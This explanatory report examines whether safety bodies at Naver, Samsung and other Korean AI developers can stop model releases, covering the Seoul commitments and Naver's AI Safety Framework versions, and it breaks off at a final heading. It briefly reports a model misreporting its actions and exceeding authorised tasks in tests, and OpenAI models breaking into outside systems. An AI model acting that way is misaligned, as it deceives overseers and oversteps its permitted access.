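# Safety committees and release decisions at Naver, Samsung and other Korean AI developers

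## What Korean developers promised in Seoul

South Korea is one of a few countries where several companies train their own large AI models. Naver, Samsung Electronics, LG AI Research, Kakao, SK Telecom and KT all do, and all six name people or committees responsible for judging whether an AI model or service is safe. It is harder to establish how much power those people have to delay a launch that a business unit or an executive wants. In Seoul in May 2024, Korean developers made two public promises, one of which includes a rule on when a company must not release a model.

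In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to a meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. On the opening day, 21 May, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises on severe risks from the most capable AI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists two Korean companies among them, Naver and Samsung Electronics. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but Naver and Samsung remain the only Korean signatories.

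The Seoul AI Business Pledge, a more general promise of responsible AI, followed on 22 May at a forum alongside the summit. Fourteen companies made the pledge, including all six Korean developers, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. So Naver and Samsung have made both promises, and the other four have made only the Pledge.

### The six companies and their models

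Naver, which runs Korea's best-known search engine, develops the HyperCLOVA X model family. ZDNet Korea's *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?* (이, 2026) quoted a Naver official in October 2026 who called HyperCLOVA X the company's base model and said work on larger versions was continuing.

Samsung Electronics has a family of AI models called Gauss, but its current version is unclear. Gizchina's *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026) describes traces of a new Gauss model in a test version of Samsung's phone software. TecStudio's *One UI 9.5 revela pistas de um modelo Gauss 4* (2026) gives the name as Gauss 4, but cautions that such names point to internal tests, not an official announcement.

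LG AI Research, LG Group's AI research arm, develops the EXAONE family of models. On 9 November 2026 it opened K-EXAONE 2.5 to outside developers free of charge, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). The company describes the model as a technology verification version, made by further training K-EXAONE 2.0.

Kakao owns KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messenger. *쉬운 일은 폰에서" 카카오 AI, GPU 덜 쓰는 '카나나' 전략*, by the Newspim reporter 이, describes Kakao's Kanana family of models, which range from those small enough for a phone to a top tier for the hardest requests. Seoul Shinmun's *카카오, AI 판단 돕는 의사결정 모델 오픈소스 공개* (2026) covers the newest release, Kanana-2-v-decide, which helps AI agents sort enquiries and choose tools.

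SK Telecom, a mobile operator, builds the A.X family of AI models. Its current large model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), up from 519 billion in its predecessor, according to Telecompaper's *SKT releases 688 Bn-parameter AI model for industrial and consumer use*.

KT, another telecoms company, makes Mi:dm. In November 2026, Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro was on sale through OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models (서, 2026, *업스테이지 이어 KT도 '오픈라우터' 입성…국산 AI 모델 글로벌 진출 확대*, iNews24).

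Several of these companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. SK Telecom and Kakao have put models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and LG published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0. Anyone can then keep a copy, and withdrawing the model later does not remove those copies, so a safety body that wants to stop such a release has to act beforehand.

Developers also face considerable pressure to release. Korea's science ministry is running a contest for home-grown foundation models, and in February 2027 it will choose two winners from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and a start-up called Upstage. According to Newspim's *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026), the winners will get the first offer of a place in a "frontier AI" project with roughly 5 trillion won of planned investment. LG produced K-EXAONE 2.5 in eight weeks and intends to keep releasing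 intermediate versions. iNews24's *KT, 1200억 파라미터 '믿음 K 3.0 프로' 이달 출시* (안, 2026) gives performance, efficiency and business needs as the reasons for KT launching the Pro version of Mi:dm K 3.0 instead of the basic one. It doesn't mention safety among those reasons, though a launch preview in the trade press could easily leave out a safety review that took place.

### The rule against release

The Commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. The first four paragraphs together form a procedure for deciding whether to release a model.

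A signatory must assess its model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them, with specific examples. It then sets out how it will keep risk below those thresholds, such as by changing the model's behavior or protecting unreleased weights from theft.

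Under Paragraph IV, the company continues to develop and deploy its models only if it judges that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after mitigation, would stay below the threshold. If the risk is too high, the company must mitigate further. If no mitigation can reduce the risk enough, the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a stop rule, a written condition under which a model must stay unreleased, and it also covers development.

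The Commitments do not list severe risks. On the summit's last day, 27 countries, including South Korea, and the European Union agreed on a separate statement that gives some examples. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, mentions these examples: help with acquiring chemical or biological weapons, and an AI's ability to evade human oversight.

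Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them. The thresholds should take in the views of trusted parties, including the home government "as appropriate", and risk assessments should consider results from independent evaluators, also "as appropriate". No outsider has a vote in these decisions, however. A company that sets its thresholds high enough could keep the promise without ever having to hold anything back. The main protection against this is the duty to explain the thresholds publicly, which at least lets readers see where the company set them.

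A bigger difficulty for the Korean signatories is that the Commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined in the text as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It is doubtful that any Korean model meets that definition in late 2026. LG did not sign, but its plans provide a rough gauge. It hopes to reach "frontier-level performance" by January 2027, which implies that its K-EXAONE 2.5 model is not there yet. Newspim points out that LG tested that model itself and compared it with a lighter DeepSeek model instead of DeepSeek's best.

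Much of what the two signatories release is even further from the frontier. In June 2026, Naver's subsidiary Naver Cloud released HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a small model that can run on drones and tactical vehicles. Its general capability is far below the frontier, so on a plain reading the stop rule does not cover it, even though mistakes on a drone could be serious. Signatories have to consider the context in which people will use a model only if the model counts as frontier AI. A company can write a wider rule into its safety framework, the published document on how it handles AI risk, so Naver's and Samsung's frameworks could cover models that the stop rule does not.

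Naver's next large model might qualify as frontier AI under the Commitments. In June, Electronic Times reporter 현 (2026) wrote in *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* that Naver Cloud was developing a HyperCLOVA X model of about 500 billion parameters to compete with Chinese models. Size alone does not make a model frontier AI, and the Commitments do not specify who decides whether a model qualifies, so in practice Naver will probably decide.

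The Commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty, so nobody can enforce them. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but said in the British government's press release that regulation would have to accompany it. Freshfields was less concerned, noting that voluntary promises have long been used to govern emerging technology. Both views can be right. A public promise gives critics something definite to hold a company to if they can find out what the company did, but the Commitments are fairly weak on disclosure. Signatories promise to be transparent with the public about how they carry out the Commitments, except for sensitive commercial information whose disclosure would do disproportionate harm. The text does not require them to publish individual decisions to release or withhold a model.

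### Who inside the company would say no

Paragraph VI, a single sentence on internal governance, commits signatories to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to carry out the earlier paragraphs.

The Commitments do not name the kind of body that should make the decision, and they set no measure for "sufficient". They contain no veto and no procedure for when the safety staff object and the chief executive disagrees. Under the wording of paragraph VI, a company could comply with either a committee of directors empowered to block a launch or a small team that writes advice for the head of the product. The difference between these depends on where each body sits in the company, so the layers of a large Korean company need some explanation.

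Shareholders elect the company's board of directors, which oversees management and makes the largest decisions. Some directors are executives, while outside directors have no management job at the company. The chief executive runs the business day to day and usually holds the title of representative director, which carries the legal power to act for the company.

A board committee is a group of directors to whom the board has delegated part of its work, such as auditing or overseeing major risks. Companies also have committees of managers, who report to the chief executive. The Korean word *wiwonhoe*, like the English "committee", can mean either, but the difference matters a great deal for release decisions. A committee of managers may be able to stop a product team, but it normally cannot overrule the chief executive. A committee of directors could do so if the board gave it that power,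 though directors meet only occasionally and depend heavily on what management chooses to show them.

Many large companies also belong to a business group, a family of legally separate companies (affiliates) under common control. Each affiliate has its own board, and above the boards there may be a group chairman, a holding company, or a council that coordinates strategy across the group, such as SK Group's SUPEX Council. Such a council is not any affiliate's board, but an affiliate's chief executive has good reason to listen to it. Sports Chosun's *Koo Kwang-mo stresses focus and prioritization in pursuit of a “technology supergap”* (2026) credits the rapid progress of K-EXAONE partly to the priorities of LG's group chairman. Press coverage tends to flatter chairmen in this way, and the article is not evidence that Koo decides on releases, but it does show why an organisation chart that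 ends at LG AI Research may be incomplete.

Companies also have layers below the board. SK Telecom runs its AI business as an in-house company, the AI CIC, headed by Yoo Kyung-sang. The Newspim reporter 조 described Yoo's strategy in *유경상 SKT AI CIC장 "AI 경쟁, 모델 성능 넘어 '개선 속도'가 좌우"*. An in-house company is a division with unusual freedom but no separate legal existence, so the only board above it is SK Telecom's. Naver Cloud, by contrast, is a separate company. The Commitments list the signatory simply as "Naver" and have no clause on subsidiaries. It would be strange if Naver could escape its promise by having a subsidiary build the model, but the wording does not settle whether the parent or the subsidiary would have to stop a release.

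### What all six signed

The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) is broader and commits companies to less before a launch. It covers three priorities: responsible development, sustainable innovation, and fair distribution of AI's benefits.

Only the first bears directly on safety decisions. The companies commit to "robust internal governance and risk management policies" for AI development. Under those policies, they should identify and evaluate risks and vulnerabilities, feed the results of internal evaluations back into the model's life cycle, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. The policies should also include outside evaluations "where appropriate", for instance by a government AI safety institute.

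The Pledge sets no thresholds and no conditions under which a company must refrain from releasing a model. A company could evaluate a model, find and record a serious fault, release the model anyway and respond to the incidents that followed without clearly breaking any sentence of the text, though this would be a poor way to honour the promise.

I don't think Kakao or KT accepted the stop rule in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by making the Pledge. The companies that made the Pledge "recognize" the Commitments, alongside other international texts, and say they will work towards responsible development in line with them. This could generously be read as indirect acceptance of the stop rule, but "recognize" is too weak a verb to support that reading.

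Recognising a document is a weaker step than adopting it, and there would be little reason to keep two lists of signatories if joining one meant joining both. Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, also presented the Pledge as a voluntary commitment to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits, and did not mention withholding models.

The Pledge's governance clause is broader than that of the Commitments because it applies to AI models in general, not only frontier models. It therefore covers Naver's small model for drones and any model Samsung puts on a phone. Much of the rest of the Pledge promotes the spread of AI through investment, training, work with smaller firms, and a commitment to launch services that improve daily life, especially for socially vulnerable groups. The Pledge could therefore be cited as readily to support releasing a product as to support delaying it.

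The split between the two lists looks more awkward in 2026 than it did in 2024. LG AI Research is aiming at frontier performance. In *SKT, 서울대·KAIST와 AI 수학 추론 강화...난제 해결 도전*, the Newspim reporter 심 wrote in October that SK Telecom wants its work on mathematical reasoning to lay a basis for research into recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own performance. Neither company has signed the Commitments, which were meant for ambitions of this kind.

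Korea's framework law on AI, the AI Basic Act, has been in force alongside both promises since 22 January 2026. It supports the industry and imposes legal duties on AI businesses, including particular duties for "high-impact AI", the Act's term for AI in listed areas where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights.

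## How to tell whether a safety body can stop a release

Neither Seoul promise requires a safety committee to hold release authority, the power to decide whether a model or service may launch, must wait or must not launch. A committee's name doesn't reliably show whether it has this power. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of governance practices, defines an AI ethics committee as a body that approves and monitors AI projects, but a few lines later says that the committee reviews proposals and gives the project team feedback and guidance. The committee can stop a project only if the team needs its approval, because the team can ignore feedback.

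*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats whether a board's decisions are binding as a choice the company makes when setting it up, along with the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources. For an outsider who wants to know whether a board can stop a particular launch, seven narrower questions are more useful.

### Seven questions about a launch

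| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What triggers a review? | A written list of events, such as a new model or a major update, that the service team cannot waive | The service team asks for a review when it sees a need |
| 2. Who assesses the risk? | Testers outside the service team, working on the version due for release | The service team, with its own checklist |
| 3. Who decides? | One named body or officer | "The company", or several bodies in no clear order |
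| 4. Does the launch wait for approval? | Yes, nothing goes out before the deciding body records its approval | The launch date stands while the review runs |
| 5. Is there a stop rule? | Yes, in writing and fixed before testing | A promise to consider or minimise risk |
| 6. Who can overrule the body, and does that leave a record? | Only the board of directors, in writing and with reasons | Any senior executive, by word of mouth |
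| 7. Whom do its members report to? | Directors, or an executive with no stake in the launch | The head of the business that wants the launch |

The service team is the business-side team that plans, builds and runs the product. If it also decides what needs a review, the other six answers matter only for the cases it chooses to send. Updates are the most likely to go unreviewed, because a company can make a model much riskier without changing it, by connecting it to customers' accounts. A review can also be triggered well before launch. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

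A release gate requires a launch to wait for a named body's approval. If the company has no stop rule, that body can hold up any launch but is also free to approve it. A stop rule without a gate depends on somebody noticing in time that a model has met the rule's condition.

A published framework can score well without making clear whether a safety body can stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 75% for its protocol on go/no-go decisions, mainly because of a rule that the developer must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of mitigation. This comes close to requiring the developer to stop a release, but "restrict" could mean a limited launch, and the rule as quoted in the paper doesn't specify who would apply it. The same developer scores 90% for having a governance board of senior officers and 0% for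 naming a person responsible for each risk.

Almost every body inside a company answers to someone who can overrule it. This is not a flaw in itself, because safety staff can be wrong. A signed record of the reasons for an override matters because the executive who signs it takes personal responsibility for the decision, and directors or investigators can find the record later.

Reporting lines matter because whoever sets a reviewer's pay and promotion can influence the review, but they can be hard to judge from outside. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the change would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development and launch decisions. He may well be right, but the executive in charge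 of the people who might object to a model must also deliver research.

Few companies publish answers to all seven questions. A missing answer counts as unknown rather than weak, because a company may have a strict launch procedure that it hasn't published. Not every launch needs seven strong answers, because directors who had to review every minor correction would soon approve everything without reading it.

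### Four grades of power

Who decides, whether the launch waits and who can overrule the body together fix its formal power, which comes in four grades.

A body *informs* if it tests, studies or reports on AI risks but nobody has to consult it about a particular launch. It *advises* if the decision-maker receives its recommendation on a launch but can reject it. It *delays* if a launch has to wait for its approval but an executive above it can lift the hold. It *decides* if only the board of directors can reverse its refusal.

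Escalation, which means passing a case to a higher body, can fall under either of the middle grades. It counts as a power to delay if the launch stops while the higher body considers the case, but only as advice if preparations continue and the launch date stays the same.

Each grade applies to one body and one kind of release, because the same committee might decide on a new flagship model but never be told about a small one. If a case can be escalated through several layers, as at Naver, which has three from service team to board, each layer needs its own grade. Asking all six Korean developers how they would handle the same risky release makes their answers comparable.

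The top grade does not guarantee that a committee is independent. If the chief executive chairs the committee and makes its final decisions, the committee's power to decide belongs to the chief executive. In that case, whom the members report to matters more than the committee's formal rank.

Company documents often describe a safety body's role with verbs that fit several levels of authority. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a safety committee of its board "performs oversight of major model releases". Oversight could mean reading a report after a launch or stopping the launch beforehand, and only the detailed rules can show which is meant.

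### A highest body with no gate

A hypothetical developer's website calls its AI Safety Committee the company's "highest decision-making body" on AI safety. The committee meets every three months, sets safety policy and hears reports on serious problems. Its members are the chief technology officer, the head of legal affairs and the heads of two business units.

One of those units is about to launch a health assistant. Two weeks before launch, the company's red team, which tries to make systems fail, finds that the assistant sometimes recommends dangerous doses of common medicines. It reports this to the committee's secretary, who puts it on the agenda for the next meeting, five weeks away. The launch checklist requires signatures from information security, legal affairs and the head of the unit. All three sign, and the assistant launches on schedule. When the committee meets, it orders a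 correction.

The website is accurate, because no other body in the company has more authority over AI safety. The committee decides on policy, but for this launch it only provided information, and did so too late. It would have been able to stop the release if the checklist had also required its recorded approval before launch and it had been able to meet at short notice.

### The three lines of defence

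Most listed companies organise their risk management around a model called the three lines of defence, which spread through banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) described how AI companies could use it. He found no public sign at the time that the big technology companies had adopted it, although they all seemed to have internal auditors.

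The first line is the operating teams, who build the product and manage its risks from day to day. In an AI company, this line runs from the manager of a single product to the executive in charge of development or research. The second line is the risk function, usually the risk management, legal and compliance teams. It provides expertise to the operating teams and monitors and challenges how they handle risk. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors. Auditors have to be independent of management, which includes both the operating teams and the risk staff.

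The model doesn't give any of the three lines a veto. To "challenge" a launch could mean refusing a signature or writing a critical memo, so a company could follow the model fully and still have no release gate. Auditors are even less likely to stop a particular launch, and Schuett notes that people in other industries often see them as intervening too late. But an auditor could warn the directors that teams routinely skip a gate that company policy requires.

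Several Korean developers have a safety centre or similar unit that reports to an executive. The unit is second-line if it tests and challenges products that other teams build. If it also trains the model to refuse harmful requests or writes the filters, that work is first-line, and the unit ends up assessing its own safeguards. It cannot be third-line while it reports to an executive.

Schuett is wary of relying on technical safety and ethics teams even for the second line, because they rarely see risk management as their job. He suggests an ethics board could take on some third-line work if it is organisationally independent of management.

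The model has many critics. Arndorfer and Minto, whose work on banks Schuett summarises, found that second-line staff are often too close to the people pursuing profit and lack the expertise to challenge them. Zhivitskaya adds that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of regulators and external auditors.

There is little evidence that the model works. Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk, only studies of internal audit alone. In one of these, Carcello and colleagues surveyed 37 chief auditors at multinationals in Germany, and managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. This study measured only perceptions, and most of the companies don't build AI. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) has since argued for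 the third line at AI companies in particular. For judging release authority, the model is best used to identify who is independent of whom.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the case for informal influence

OpenAI's internal safety body advises on releases but does not decide them. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews each covered launch and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to launch, appoints the group's members and can act without the group. The board may reverse the decision, the company documents the group's reasoning, and a stop rule requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the same decision roles, though The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier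 RL Training* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. Anthropic's first policy, of 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that version 3, of February 2026, abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic says that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. In April 2026 it also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its directors, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gives the trust power over the assessment but not the release. Formal rules do not settle whether a model is released. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the model, which it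 had planned to launch in October, after it misreported some of its actions and exceeded its authorised tasks in internal tests.

One serious objection to grading safety bodies by their formal powers is that informal influence can matter more, and the Astra decision supports it. OpenAI's safety group has no veto, yet the company held back a commercially attractive model that, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks. A safety chief whom the chief executive trusts may be able to stop a launch with a phone call, while a committee with a veto may never use it if its members know what the chief executive wants. A group chairman with no formal role in a launch may be able to end it with a remark.

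Even so, Astra is weaker evidence than it looks. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on why the model fell short, but does not report who made the decision or whether anyone senior wanted to launch anyway. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks has the same weakness as evidence. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei calling the delay precautionary. An executive's choice to delay shows that the company can wait, but only a disagreement between the executive and a safety body would show whether that body could force a delay.

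Schuett considers a similar objection, that finding gaps in risk management depends more on capable and willing people than on structure, and replies that both are necessary and neither is sufficient. For release decisions this is slightly too strong, since a persuasive adviser can sometimes stop a release without any formal power. But that influence tends to end when the adviser leaves. OpenAI's previous safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, resigned two months before the Astra decision, and Jain took over temporarily. A new head of safety would inherit any formal power to block a release, but would have to earn the chief executive's trust.

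Outsiders can also check a safety body's written powers more easily than its relationships. The four grades therefore measure formal power, and known decisions to hold something back should be listed beside the grade as separate evidence. The most informative evidence would be a record of a launch that a business unit wanted and a safety body stopped, showing who objected and who had the final word.

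## Naver's rules for releasing or holding back AI

Naver has published two versions of its AI Safety Framework (ASF), and only the older one contains a rule for stopping a release. ASF Beta, from June 2024, has a matrix in which one cell reads "Do not deploy AI systems" and another requires holding a system back until Naver has added safeguards. ASF 2.0, from July 2026, has a new matrix in which no cell prevents a launch, though the riskiest services get an impact assessment beforehand and further evaluation afterwards.

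### The loss-of-control scale

NAVER (2024) dated the first version of its framework 17 June 2024, four weeks after it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The framework covers two kinds of risk, loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", where people can no longer influence what the systems do. Misuse means people using AI for dangerous purposes, such as biochemical weapons, or against its intended purpose.

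For loss of control, Naver has an "AI risk assessment scale", which mostly sets when systems are reviewed. It has three levels: hyperscale AI, frontier AI (the most capable systems that exist now or will exist within a few years) and future AI. Hyperscale AI has no review cycle. Naver aims to review frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has risen sixfold. It will decide how to review future AI once those systems' capabilities are clearer.

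A sixfold rise in ability is hard to measure, so Naver allows training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a proxy. If Naver reviews a model in January and in February finishes a successor that took six times as much compute, it reviews the successor in February instead of waiting until April. Compute is easy to count, but with little extra training, a model can also improve through better data or become riskier when it gains access to tools. Naver would have to catch those cases in its three-month review.

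The scale determines when Naver assesses a system. It does not define which results would be too dangerous or what Naver would do about them, although the Commitments require signatories to define both. So even in 2024, Naver had no specific stop rule for loss of control. The Korean original, also by NAVER (2024), expresses noticeably less concern about the risk than the English version, which says Naver takes it "seriously". The Korean version adds that the risk does not rise steadily with performance, that some people think it could arise as AI advances, and that Naver will monitor it in view of public concern.

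### The misuse matrix of 2024

For misuse, Naver classifies a system by its purpose, general or special, and by how much it needs safety guardrails.

| ASF Beta | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until Naver has added safeguards |
| **Special purpose** | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

Three of the four cells restrict release. Naver can release a general-purpose system with a high need for safeguards once the company judges that it has reduced the risk enough. The cell for special-purpose systems with the same need has no such condition, so on a plain reading it permanently bars their release.

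Naver's own wording makes the ban on deployment look less firm. The framework introduces the case with "in theory". According to the press release Naver issued the same day, it withholds any system that needs extensive safeguards, whatever the system's purpose, until it has adequately reduced the risk. This makes the ban a delay. Both versions are still stop rules, because the system stays unreleased while the risk remains.

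The bigger weakness is that Naver doesn't define the categories well. In the English text, its one example of a special purpose is "biochemical weaponization". Read literally, this means Naver would offer a weapons tool to authorised users if the tool needed few safeguards. The Korean text instead gives the development of biochemical substances, which makes more sense because a company could reasonably offer such a tool to qualified chemists. Naver says its departments work together to estimate the probability of risks, but it sets no probability at which a low need for safeguards becomes a high one. A service team in a hurry would have good reason to argue that its system has a "general" purpose and a "low" need for safeguards, and the framework gives a reviewer little evidence to use against that argument.

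### What ASF 2.0 protects, and how it grades services

Naver published ASF 2.0 on 7 July 2026 (NAVER, 2026). It begins with a risk taxonomy, a grid of three protected groups and three protected values. The groups are users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". The values are life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination.

This gives nine categories. For example, a shopping agent that orders the wrong item harms users' economic value, while a search answer that disparages an ethnic minority is discrimination against members of society. Naver gives no example of a threat to the life and physical safety of an ecosystem, and it doesn't specify who belongs to the ecosystem. In practice its staff have a more detailed list to work from, since 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) reports 110 separate risks.

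The grid lists harms to look for, including everyday ones, such as financial loss, that ASF Beta's two main risks barely covered. Naver uses a separate matrix to decide what to do about a service.

In that matrix, the "special domain" covers the areas that the AI Basic Act classifies as high-impact AI. Everything else is the general domain, which Naver divides into services with a broad scope of use and those with a narrow one.

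| ASF 2.0 | Naver's grade | Action |
|---|---|---|
| **Special domain, high impact** | High risk | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating safety afterwards |
| **Special domain, low impact** | Notable risk | Set safety measures in advance to suit the service |
| **General domain, broad scope** | Notable risk | Set safety measures in advance, allowing for many kinds of use |
| **General domain, narrow scope** | Low risk | Set safety measures, then respond and improve after launch |

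"Impact" here means impact on the protected groups and values. In the general domain, the matrix largely uses scope in place of impact, because Naver reasons that a service's impact can change as its scope grows. The matrix has no cell for a narrow service with a high impact, though Naver's explanation suggests that such a service would count as a notable risk.

AI Tab, Naver's conversational search service, shows how the grading might work. It recommends products and places and connects users to shopping and booking, and it passed four million users about two months after its trial launch in April 2026, according to 박, in *네이버, AI탭 안전성까지 챙긴다…‘ASF 2.0’ 공개*. AI Tab looks like a general-domain service with broad scope, so Naver would have to set safety measures in advance but would not have to carry out the full impact assessment.

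### The missing stop rule

None of the four actions in the new matrix restricts release. The matrix no longer includes the instructions to withhold a system and not to deploy it, or the rule that limited some systems to authorised users. Naver must carry out the impact assessment before launching a service in the highest-risk cell, but no written rule in ASF 2.0 requires it to delay or cancel the launch if the service does very badly.

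ASF 2.0 comes closest to setting a condition for release in its passage on safety evaluation, where Naver writes that it uses the results to "determine whether the service meets our safety standards". Naver presumably intends some consequence for a service that fails, and it may have an internal rule that such a service has to wait. ASF 2.0 does not include the standards. It also omits the consequence of failing them, which ASF Beta stated explicitly.

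ASF 2.0 also drops the loss-of-control scale, the three-month reviews and the sixfold trigger. Naver says the new taxonomy builds on the misuse risks in ASF Beta, and it doesn't mention loss of control. The timing is awkward because the closing pages of ASF 2.0 describe AI agents that reason and act on their own within limits that users set. Keeping autonomous systems under control is a more practical problem for Naver now than it was in 2024, even though a shopping agent is far from being able to disempower humanity. Naver promises to look for risks that need new definitions as agents spread, so some version of the scale could return.

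The meaning of "special" has also changed, which matters for the most severe misuse. Under ASF Beta, Naver had to block dangerous specialist abilities in a general-purpose system, and to withhold the system if it needed more safeguards. Under ASF 2.0, a service's domain depends on the area in which people use it. An all-purpose chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent would probably be a general-domain service, and the general domain has no grade above "notable". The harm fits in the taxonomy, under the life and physical safety of members of society, but Naver no longer has a written duty to withhold the chatbot.

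### A health-information service under both versions

Suppose Naver plans a service that answers the public's questions about symptoms and medicines. In testing, it usually gives sound advice but sometimes fails to warn that two common medicines are dangerous when taken together.

Under ASF Beta, a reviewer first decides whether the service has a general or special purpose. Health information for everyone is closer to general use than to biochemical work, Naver's example of a special purpose. The need for safeguards is high because a missing warning could kill someone. The service therefore belongs in the category of systems that Naver withholds. It could launch after Naver had fixed the warnings, perhaps by checking each answer against a database of drug interactions, and judged the remaining risk low enough.

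If the reviewer decides that medicine is a special purpose, the same need for safeguards puts the service under "do not deploy". If the reviewer instead thought this special-purpose service needed few safeguards, Naver could offer it to authorised users, such as pharmacists, but not to the public.

Under ASF 2.0, the reviewer starts with the taxonomy. The missing warning threatens the lives and physical safety of users and of other people, such as a child whose parent asks about medicine. Advice that works less well for women than for men would be a discrimination risk, and a recommendation to buy a useless remedy would be an economic risk.

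The next step is to determine the domain, which depends on whether the service counts as high-impact AI. The legal scholar 박 notes in *공공부문 AI 보안, N2SF 2.0 제정 필요성…AI시대 새로운 안전장치* that Article 33 of the Act has a procedure for confirming this. If the service is high-impact, the risk to life puts it in the top cell, so Naver assesses its impact before launch and keeps evaluating it afterwards. If it isn't, perhaps because it only offers general information, it is a broad general-domain service and Naver sets safety measures in advance.

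A conscientious team would find the missing warnings under either framework, and the taxonomy might well lead it to problems that the older matrix would have missed. The frameworks differ when the head of the service wants to launch despite a known fault. Under ASF Beta, a reviewer could point to a written instruction to withhold the service. Under ASF 2.0, the reviewer could insist on an assessment or safety measures, but would have to argue about whether they were good enough, and no rule determines whether the service can launch if they were not.

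### Naver's reasons for the change

Naver gives three reasons for the new framework. First, it is building AI into its existing services, so the same model can carry different risks from one service to another. Second, those services increasingly combine several models, some from outside the company. Third, Naver must now comply with the AI Basic Act. Song Dae-seop, Naver's AI safety policy leader, said the task had grown from making one model safe to running services that combine models for tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*).

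The same model can pose different risks in different services. 이데일리 gives search, shopping and weather as examples, and a wrong forecast is plainly less serious than wrong medical advice. But ASF Beta already covered services. The Korean original defines an "AI system" as including both AI models and AI services, and it labels the cells of the matrix as levels of "AI service risk". The English version leaves out both details, which may be why ASF Beta looks more like a framework for models than it was. Lee's description of the old criteria as a single standard centred on performance fits the loss-of-control scale, but not the misuse matrix, which already took account of what a system was for.

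More services now combine several models, which is a better argument, at least against the scale. Naver may not know how much compute another company used to train its model, and the total compute behind five models reveals little about what they can do together. But Naver Cloud still trains its own large models, and the sixfold trigger would work for those. The argument also doesn't explain why the stop rule is gone, since Naver can withhold a combination of models as easily as a single one.

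Naver adopted the Act's category for its special domain because of the new law, so its teams do not have to work with two definitions of a high-risk area. But a company can keep rules stricter than the law requires. The Act also does not change the stop rule that Naver accepted in Seoul. Neither version of the ASF mentions the Commitments by name.

A stronger argument for the change than any Naver makes is that "do not deploy", read literally, bars every special-purpose system with a high need for safeguards, however good those safeguards are. That would bar many useful medical tools, and people would be tempted to ignore such a blunt rule or classify systems differently to avoid it. Assessing each service on its merits is more sensible. Naver could have done that and kept a stop rule by adding that a service may not launch until the assessment shows an acceptable risk. The cell for general-purpose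 systems in ASF Beta already worked much like this.

### Which version is in force

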